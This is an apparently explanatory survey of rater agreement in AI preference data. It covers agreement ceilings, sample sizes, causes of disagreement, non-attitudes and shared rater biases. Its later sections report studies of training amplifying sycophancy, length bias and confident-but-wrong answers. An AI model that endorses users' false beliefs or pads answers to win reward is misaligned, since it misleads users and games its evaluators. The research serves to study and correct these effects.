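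Other studies report figures that need some conversion. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers chose between AI-generated designs, with no option to call a tie. On average, a designer sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would score about 69%, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority (the paper puts this chance level at 62.5%, which is too low). The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Two designers on the same panel therefore agreed, on average, on 0.173 + 0.6 × 0.361 + 0.4 × 0.466 ≈ 58% of pairs.

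Zhu and colleagues converted older data on everyday tastes in the same way. People agreed on about 57% of pairs when they ranked sushi, which is roughly how often the professional designers agreed about design, and on about 61% when they rated films.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports weighted kappas for two datasets of model responses. Raters for MultiPref compared the responses directly, while raters for HelpSteer2 graded each one and the researchers took the difference between the grades.

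| Year | Source | Raters | Task | Ties | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Vendor's freelancers | Best of four Reddit summaries | Not allowed | 46% |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Trained contractors | Better of two summaries | Left out | 72% |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Contractors, screened and unscreened | Responses to varied prompts | Unclear | 73% and 77% |
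| 2023 | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Mostly graduate students | Chatbot answers | Counted, then left out | 63–67%, then 81–82% |
| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Graduate students | Better of two responses | Counted | 59% |
| 2025 | OpenAI's GDPval | Professionals in the occupation | Work products | Unclear | 71% |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four raters per item | Better of two responses | Counted | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
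| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters per item | Difference between two grades | Counted | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| 2026 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts | Research reports | Unclear | 71% |
| 2026 | Zhu and colleagues | Professional designers | Graphic designs | Not allowed | 58% |

We can't rank the raters by skill from these rows. The 46% from 2019 is further above chance than the 58% from 2026, because the 2019 raters chose among four options and the 2026 designers chose between two. The items also differ in difficulty. In OpenAI's 2020 project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. That range is as wide as most of the differences in the table.

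The same raters can agree at very different rates on different questions. The two PairPref raters agreed 99% of the time on whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation, but chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies only 62% of the time. Filtering also affects measured agreement. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out comparisons with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back before calculating kappa.

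### What agreement implies for a reward model

A reward model can match raters more often than they match each other. To see why, let q be the chance that a rater chooses the majority view, meaning the response most potential raters would prefer. If raters judge independently and q is the same for every item, the formula for expert answer keys applies again:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Writing a for the agreement rate and solving for q gives

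q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

At 73% agreement, q is (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84. A model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match a single rater about 84% of the time. Two raters match each other less often because either can depart from the majority. To score higher, the model would need information about the particular rater.

This makes some published comparisons less surprising. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons without ties, while people agreed with each other on 81%. The formula puts the highest possible agreement with people at 89%, so GPT-4 could exceed the human rate and still be imperfect. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly reports that Anthropic's 2022 reward model agreed with crowd workers more often than the company's researchers did.

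For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers graded 900 AI responses. Agreement between a typical worker's grades and the average of the others' had an alpha of 0.32, while agreement between an AI judge's grades and the human average had an alpha of 0.58. The judge therefore predicted the group's grades better than a typical member did, though this doesn't show that the group's grades were right.

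Developers can also set the ceiling too low. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their votes, and concludes that its own system, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. The formula gives a higher ceiling, about 83% when the model is scored against one expert's vote and about 92% when it is scored against the majority of three. The model may therefore be responsible for more of the remaining errors than the paper suggests.

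#### When the assumptions fail

Some items are clearer than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents two comparisons from OpenAI's summary data, one on which raters split 11–11 and one on which they were unanimous.

Suppose all raters agree on 46% of items and each chooses at random between two options on the other 54%. Two raters then agree on 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73% of items, the same as before. But even a perfect model would match a single rater only 73% of the time, because it can't predict random choices. So when two raters agree on 73% of items, the ceiling on a model's agreement with a single rater could be anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on how much the level of agreement varies between items.

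Extra votes on each item help narrow this range. If every item has a real majority view, as the constant-q formula assumes, taking the majority of three raters should raise agreement from 72% to 78%, close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues found. The coin-toss version predicts no rise. The designers' votes also fit constant q better. That formula predicts unanimous votes on about 16% of pairs and 3–2 splits on 45%, close to the actual 17% and 47%, while the coin-toss version predicts 20% and 53%. For these two datasets, the upper end of the range is the better guess.

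Zhu and colleagues use the 74.1% match with the majority as their main ceiling and call any score above 78% suspect. Both figures call for caution. The 74.1% counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Without that vote, and with a 2–2 split counted as half a match, a designer matches the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time. Their trained model's accuracy was 61.1%, so it may already be about as good as one more designer. If q is constant, a perfect model could match the majority of five about 83% of the time, which is above the 78% cutoff.

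Raters who share a preference for long responses, or experts who learned the same errors from a textbook, agree more often than independent raters would. The extra agreement raises the calculated ceiling on how well a model can match them, but it doesn't make their judgments any better.

Raters also don't all have the same q. For example, a quarter of them might consistently prefer brief answers. A model given each rater's identity could then exceed the ceiling for a model without that information.

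Even such a personalized model has a limit, because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time, or 59% where their original preference had been slight. Applying the formula to this self-agreement gives a ceiling of about 80% for a model that knows each person's tastes perfectly. This ceiling is very rough, because with only 75 repeats the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

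### How many items to rate twice

The standard error of an agreement rate a, measured on n separate items with two raters each, is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

If raters agree on 73% of 400 items, the standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 400) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true rate probably lies between 69% and 77%. With 100 items the margin is almost 9 points, and with 1,600 it is just over 2.

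A developer needs many more items to measure improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 73% to 78%, it would have to double-rate about 1,160 items before the change and another 1,160 after it.

The precision of an agreement rate depends on the number of repeated items, not on their share of the project. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five raters each. In a project with 60,000 comparisons, 5% is 3,000 items, which is plenty for an overall rate, but in a project with 2,000 it is only 100. A developer that wants separate rates for law and medicine would need about 400 repeated items from each field for a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points.

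Several comparisons from one prompt aren't fully independent, because a confusing prompt can cause disagreement on all of them. Suppose 400 comparisons come from 40 prompts, with ten comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1 within prompts. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.4, from 2.2 to 3.1 points. PairPref dealt with a similar problem by drawing 5,000 random samples from its own data, keeping related items together, and recalculating agreement for each sample. The spread of the results gave the margin of error.

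Collecting more than two votes per item can be worthwhile. With a budget of 1,000 judgments and an agreement rate near 73%, rating 500 items twice estimates that rate with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Rating 200 items five times reduces the standard error to between 1.7 and 1.9 points, depending on how much the items vary, and the vote splits help estimate the highest accuracy the reward model can reach. However, 200 items cover fewer kinds of prompt.

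Whatever the design, the developer should choose the items at random and keep raters from seeing each other's answers. In the MT-Bench study, researchers sometimes showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from the choice they had already made, and people were willing to change their vote in 34% of these cases.

### When high agreement is the wrong target

Coyne argues that agreement statistics suit raters who apply the designers' standard or report facts, because agreement suggests that these raters are converging on the same answer. He considers the statistics inappropriate when raters represent the public, whose members may want different things.

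Suppose 60% of people think a chatbot should be willing to joke about religion and 40% think it shouldn't. Two people chosen at random would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more than if they had guessed. Yet a random sample of 400 people would measure the 60–40 split to within about 5 points, so the survey would be accurate even though agreement was low.

Trying to raise agreement here would damage the data. If the developer dropped dissenters until 90% of pairs agreed, about 95% of the remaining raters would support the joke, and a reward model trained on their votes would treat a divided question as nearly settled. For a panel like this, the developer should instead check whether a new sample gives a similar split, or whether two random halves of the existing sample give similar splits.

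A stable split doesn't prove that raters hold the opinions they report. If 60% of careless raters click the response on the left, every new sample will show the same split as long as that response stays on the left. So the developer has to find out why raters chose as they did.

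## Finding out why raters disagree

Raters can disagree because they want different things, because some of them misread a response, because the question was vague, or because some had no view and picked an answer only because they had to. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish these causes, but they need different remedies. A developer will leave a vague question unfixed if they think the disagreement comes from a clash of values, and will drop honest raters if they mistake a real clash of values for carelessness.

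Four checks separate most of these causes: asking the same rater again, rewording the item, asking for reasons, and then comparing groups of raters. The order matters because each check rules out causes that would distort the results of the next. For example, two age groups may appear to hold different values when they only understand a word differently.

### The four checks

In a hypothetical comparison, a user has left a steady job to write a novel and asks for help planning the first year. Response A works out how long the user's savings will last and warns about the risk. Response B is encouraging and sets out a writing schedule. Twelve raters are asked "Which response is more helpful?" and split six to six.

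#### Ask the same rater again

Some days later, the developer gives each rater the same comparison again without telling them it is a hidden repeat. If a rater chooses differently the second time, the developer can show them both of their answers and ask which one they meant. A rater who misread Response A will usually recognize the mistake, but one who would be happy with either answer probably never had a preference.

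Across a whole project, repeats also show how much of the disagreement is plain inconsistency. Suppose a rater chooses A on a given item with probability p. Two separate answers from that rater then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If m is the average of p over all raters, answers from two different raters differ with probability 2m(1 − m). On average, the second figure exceeds the first by twice the variance of p between raters, so the two are equal when all raters lean the same way. This gives a simple estimate:

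share of disagreement due to inconsistency = (1 − s) / (1 − a)

If raters agree with each other on 70% of items and repeat their own answers 85% of the time when shown the same items again, inconsistency accounts for 15/30, or half, of the disagreement. If they repeat their own answers only 72% of the time, it accounts for 28/30, or 93%, and there is little point in looking for groups with different values.

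If raters remember their first answers, s will be too high. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether preference data contains real preferences, recommends placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in a separate session. It suggests repeating 5–8% of each rater's items. For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

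They also consider 15–20 repeats enough to judge one rater's consistency, which seems optimistic. If a rater's true consistency is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Pooling 20 repeats from each of 40 raters cuts the group's margin to about 3 points, so a small set of repeats per rater measures the group's consistency much more precisely than any one person's.

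#### Reword the item

A rater can give the same answer every time and still be responding to the wording or the layout. The second check is therefore to change something that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the responses or the phrasing of the question.

A reworded question has to ask for the same thing as the original. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a rewording of "Is this response helpful?". But changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion, so a rater could reasonably answer the two versions differently.

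Giving each version to half the raters requires no extra judgments, but it mixes the effect of the wording with differences between the two halves. Giving both versions to the same raters, days apart, isolates the effect of the wording better but requires more judgments. Either way, a single item with a dozen raters will show very little, so the developer should look for a pattern across many items.

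If raters' answers change when the question is reworded, the question may be unclear, or raters may be forming a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Asking about each quality of a response separately helps with both problems, but the experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev suggests that a new format may also create new disagreements.

#### Ask for reasons

Raters whose answers pass both checks should write down their reasons before they see anyone else's. In the invented example, the six who chose Response A say a helpful answer tells users something they need to know. Four of the six who chose B say the user had already decided and needed support. The other two agree that information matters, but think a chatbot shouldn't comment on the financial risks an adult takes.

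The four may be reading "helpful" differently from the other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the word can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical, and that repeats can't detect this because each rater applies their own meaning consistently. The remedy is to define the word or split the question in two, asking which response gives more useful information and which is more supportive. If the four then agree with the others on both questions, the disagreement was about what "helpful" means.

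This test is worth running because a rater with no opinion can still give a plausible reason when asked for one.

#### Compare groups of raters

The remaining two raters understand the question as the others do but give a different priority to the user's independence. The developer can now check whether such differences are related to age, country, profession or something else. It should choose which groups to compare before looking at the results. If it compares 20 pairs of groups that do not really differ, using the usual 5% threshold, on average one pair will appear to differ by chance.

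Comparing groups of raters can also reveal a misread item. In differential item functioning, the analyst matches raters from two groups who are equally strict overall and looks for individual items on which they still differ. Such an item may mean something different to each group. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend combining this method with interviews of 10–20 raters, as part of a thorough program that adds at least 50% to the cost of annotation. They reserve the program for important datasets and research.

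| What the developer finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rater switches and recognizes a mistake | Slip | Correct the answer; if slips are common, check the time limit and the screen |
| The rater switches and would accept either answer | No opinion | Offer "no preference"; leave the answer out or give it less weight |
| The answer changes with the wording or order | Unclear task, or a preference formed on the spot | Rewrite the question, ask about each quality separately, vary the order |
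| The answer is stable, but raters define a word differently | Different reading of a criterion | Define the criterion or split it |
| The answer is stable and the reading is shared | Different values | Keep the split and settle who has the authority to decide |

The developer should also run the checks on some undisputed items. Some items are disputed because raters slipped the first time, so agreement on disputed items will tend to rise in a second round whatever the developer does.

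### Causes visible in the responses

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the responses that had divided raters. They used about 10,000 comparisons from MultiPref and about 12,000 pairs of graded responses from HelpSteer2. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better. They left out pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference (one point in HelpSteer2).

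By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater clearly preferred the first response and at least one other clearly preferred the second.

The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 more pairs from each dataset by cause, and their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

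| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
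| Errors | False claims, garbled output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One unclear task is a prompt asking the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input. Raters disagreed over style when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53.

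In one example involving refusals, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response listed some, and the other said that no physical discipline is acceptable. In an example involving errors, a response to a number theory question wrongly recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, for a different task. Raters may miss a mistake like this or disagree about how much it matters.

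The four classes of disagreement call for different decisions. The guidelines can specify whether a model should ask about an unclear prompt or choose one reading. Designers can set a policy on length and refusals, and someone who knows the subject can settle a dispute over an error. How common each class is depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why disputes over safety are common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. The samples are small, so a share of 20% could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

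Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than rater error, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. Their method does not establish the first conclusion. They sorted pairs by how the responses differed, but did not ask raters why they chose as they did or whether they would choose the same way again. If one necklace answer is seven times as long as the other, raters may split because half of them prefer short answers, or because they have no view about length and chose almost at random. Only the repeated ratings and stated reasons from the earlier checks can distinguish these explanations.

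### Answers with no opinion behind them

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have studied non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no opinion on the question. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. People answer without having an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and a survey's results can shift sharply when it offers "don't know" as an option.

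Psychologists found that people often form a preference while answering a question, and called this a constructed preference. Someone may choose option A over option B, yet rate B higher when asked to rate each one. People also make different choices when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, though the two descriptions are equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to preference data. In their notation, a rater's underlying preference between two responses is 0, 1, or ∅ if there isn't one. The recorded answer depends on this preference and on conditions such as wording, order and timing. A single answer under one set of conditions can't show whether the rater has a preference, so they want developers to test whether preferences exist before deciding how to combine them.

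They looked for contradictions in PRISM, the dataset from Kirk and colleagues, and in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two ratings as an inconsistency. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

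Both figures overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the program matched prompts, but the scores were for responses, which could differ. Someone who gave a good answer 90 and a poor answer to the same question 40 would count as inconsistent. The researchers examined 136 inconsistent pairs more closely and found that only 65 had identical responses.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. It supplied only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. By the definitions in their appendix, raters had correctly scored the more harmful prompt higher in about 106 of the 240 ratings counted as inconsistent.

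#### The 44 repeated items

For the stricter test in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at cases where one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by type.

| Type of answer | Example, with one person's scores out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
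| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact (a fault in the rating process) | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

These cases show that some raters give very different scores to the same text, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose the cases for their large score gaps and do not report how many repeated items received consistent scores.

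The labels also rest on the researchers' judgment. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could hold one about a greeting, which helps explain why they labeled all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently and that an unstable preference can look exactly like no preference.

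A simpler explanation for some of the scores may be that PRISM participants scored the responses to their opening message side by side. A rater could have given the same greeting 10 next to three warmer ones and 100 next to three worse ones. Each score would reflect the rater's preference among the responses on the screen.

#### Sensitivity to wording

PluriHarms has firmer evidence on wording. The researchers considered the prompts equally harmful in three of the seven pairs, yet 16.7% of ratings for those pairs differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, with one person rating the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

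The pattern makes sense, since few people know what changing the boron level in a reactor does. The rest have to judge by how alarming the words sound, which suggests that a developer should send such prompts to someone who knows the field. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to represent harmful requests in general. A follow-up survey was also small, with two of its 15 participants (13%) sensitive to wording.

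#### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency changes the final labels. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation expected among randomly chosen prompts from that rater. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes. Most raters had a ratio below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

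The half of raters with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and let the majority decide whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority vote on 18.6% of prompts.

The filter removed half of the raters, not only a few unreliable ones. In the detailed results, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines these, keeping only the more consistent half changed about 11%. A random half of the raters would also sometimes change the verdict on borderline prompts, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

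The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who scores a mild question about drugs at 10 and a dangerous one at 95 gets a higher ratio than someone who scores both at 90, even though the first rater may be more careful. Strict raters who mark everything in a theme as very harmful will look consistent, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

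A developer that filters raters this way may therefore make its model stricter without making its data more accurate. Developers can't easily screen raters by background instead, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

#### Objections and replies

One objection is that statistical models can already handle noisy raters by giving each person and item a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the types of answer need different treatment. An answer with no preference behind it should be left out, while one that depends on the wording still gives some information about what the rater cares about. They also say that inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm scores, so their errors would not cancel out. The first reply is persuasive if a developer can tell the types apart, but the second depends on the doubtful ratio.

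The researchers argue against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. The reactor prompts support this, since carelessness alone should have affected the Goldman Sachs questions about as much. For the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100, inattention is still at least as plausible an explanation as a lack of opinion.

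Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging many judgments removes random errors but not a shared reaction to alarming words. This weakens the more practical objection that current methods work well enough because errors average out. But the team did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they accept that nobody knows whether filtering would improve one. Their evidence also comes from scores and harm ratings. They grant that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

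They agree that full testing is expensive, so they recommend starting with a few repeats. They also accept that human preferences may matter less as developers train more on tasks that a program can check, though safety training, personalization and evaluation still depend on those preferences.

### Differences that last

Some disagreement remains after every check because people want different things. Kirk and colleagues ran three case studies on PRISM's 8,011 conversations with 21 models and concluded that developers need to consider carefully which people supply which data. But participants chose their own topics, so two groups may give different scores partly because they talked about different things.

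The safety dataset DICES holds the content fixed by having large, varied groups of people rate the same 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. It contains more than 2.5 million ratings, or about 1,900 per conversation. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters were demographically balanced, and their ratings covered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy.

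*DICES Dataset* (2023) analyzes its ratings with multilevel models, which estimate differences between groups while allowing for differences between individuals. It measures varied opinions rather than removing them as errors, but notes that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from mistakes, poor task design and bad items. A gap between groups in DICES therefore shows where to look for a difference in values, but confirming one would still require repeat ratings and raters' reasons.

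Such differences can be large. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Malaysian poll on whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups. Young people nationally split 49% for the privileges and 48% for equal treatment, but 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

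If we assume for simplicity that these groups are separate and everyone takes one side, two young Malays would agree 61% of the time, two East Malaysians about 55%, and a young Malay and an East Malaysian 43%. Even when groups differ this much, people within each group often disagree, so a developer who knows only a rater's background will frequently guess that person's view wrong.

Smaller gaps hardly affect agreement. If one group favors a response by 55 to 45 and another opposes it by the same margin, agreement is 50.5% within groups and 49.5% between them. The developer should compare the groups' votes directly, but would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point gap on one question. This is a good reason to use the DICES design, in which many raters judge relatively few conversations.

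### When several answers are acceptable

Raters who must choose one response can also appear to disagree when they would accept both. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963 when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If raters have to choose between the two dates, the result is a winner even if most people consider both reasonable.

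In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt with three responses, marked each response as acceptable or not, and wrote a short reason. They could accept all three or none. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had approval from two or more of the three people. Picking a single winner would discard the other approved responses, which the researchers call "hidden consensus".

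The 79% is about what one would expect if participants had accepted roughly two-thirds of responses without regard to content. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each acceptance were an independent event with that probability, a given response would get at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and two or more responses would do so on about 80% of prompts.

Chua and colleagues also report that response position A won 57 times to B's 36 when they chose a single winner for each prompt, even though B received more approvals overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so A's lead may be partly due to how they broke ties.

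The written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against the user's career, because it offered realistic options. For a similar prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted the more practical response, and two also valued one that explained the tension between national identity and office norms. These participants could accept the same two answers without sharing an outlook.

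With 20 participants and three votes per prompt, the study is too small to show how common this is in Malaysia or elsewhere. Its question is still worth asking because it takes only one extra click per response. If all twelve raters of the advice for the novelist find both responses acceptable, the six-to-six split is a mild difference in taste. If six of them find the encouraging response unacceptable because it ignores the user's savings, the developer has a more serious dispute to settle.

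## Biases that raters share

Repeated items, reworded questions and requests for reasons help a developer explain why raters disagree, but a bias that most raters share causes no disagreement. If most raters trust a confident tone, they will choose the same confident wrong answer, and choose it again when the item is repeated without their knowledge.

A shared bias can raise agreement between raters. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters choose between them at random, so two raters agree half the time. If every rater instead picks the longer answer 80% of the time, agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

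Collecting more votes doesn't correct a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that errors in the same direction don't average out, even when every rater works alone. A developer therefore needs another kind of check, such as having an expert verify the facts or having raters compare two answers that differ in only one feature.

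### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a slight lean in the votes becomes a strong habit in the model. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Reinforcement learning usually pursues a high reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If training strikes the best possible balance, the probability of each response becomes proportional to

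starting probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the response's reward, and β measures how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model endorses it in 40% of its responses. Raters pick an endorsing response over a correcting one 55% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. With β = 1, the trained model endorses the belief 45% of the time. This rises to 65% with β = 5 and 83% with β = 10, even though raters prefer the endorsing response only 55% of the time.

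This example gives all endorsing responses the same reward, but in practice their rewards vary. Under gentle training (a small β), the model endorses more only if endorsing responses earn higher rewards on average, and they can fail to do so even when they win most comparisons. Suppose they win 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth. The average reward gap is then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ −0.11, so gentle training makes the model endorse less. A strong preference against flattery in a few pairs can therefore outweigh a slight preference for it in the rest. Under strong training, the highest rewards have the most influence, so a few endorsing responses with very high rewards can make the model endorse more.

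Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by adding a user's wrong suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated more responses and kept only the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, so selection amplified whichever preference the reward model already had, for agreement or for the truth.

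The experiment starts from finished reward models, so the earlier link, from raters' votes to the reward gap, depends on a proof that assumes unlimited data. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the misconception in it. They haven't tested this, but it would matter for projects like Anthropic's in 2022, where raters judged conversations they had held themselves. A developer can guard against it by having a second rater judge some of those conversations.

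### Length

Length is the clearest example of how a small bias among raters can come to dominate a reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open questions. Raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the scores from a reward model trained on these comparisons had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length.

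Training a language model on that reward raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also trained a model on a reward based only on length. It beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the full reward. This second result is weaker evidence because AI judges decided the comparisons, and they may also favor longer answers.

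The preference for longer answers grew because length was easy for the reward model to learn. The model scored the two answers almost equally in most comparisons. It became confident mainly where raters had preferred the longer answer, and its confident mistakes usually favored the longer answer too.

Singhal and colleagues found stronger length effects in two other datasets (59.6% and 63.1%), but those labels came from website upvotes and an automatic procedure, so they are weak evidence about paid raters. Raters also don't always prefer longer answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive. In the 2025 analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, length was also a cause of about 40% of the disagreements between raters, so a group can favor longer answers on average while many of its members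 prefer short ones.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested tone. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and hid the instruction from raters. Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark factual errors in the answers. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

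| Style | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In the assertive answers, crowd workers reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found. They also ranked the styles backwards, judging the cautious answers least accurate when these probably had the fewest errors. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences within the last column are uncertain, but the gap between the two columns is far too large to be due to chance.

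These raters would have passed standard quality checks. In a related experiment with the same list of errors, crowd workers' agreement on factual errors had a Gwet's AC1 of 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. The workers also passed more than 97% of attention checks, in which one answer belonged to a different prompt. But they rated the misplaced answers as less factual, even though those answers' only fault was that they didn't fit the prompt. Asking about accuracy in its own question therefore doesn't fully separate it from a rater's general impression.

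More assertive answers also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, perhaps partly because better answers sound more assured. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, since the models differed in other ways.

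### Agreement with the user

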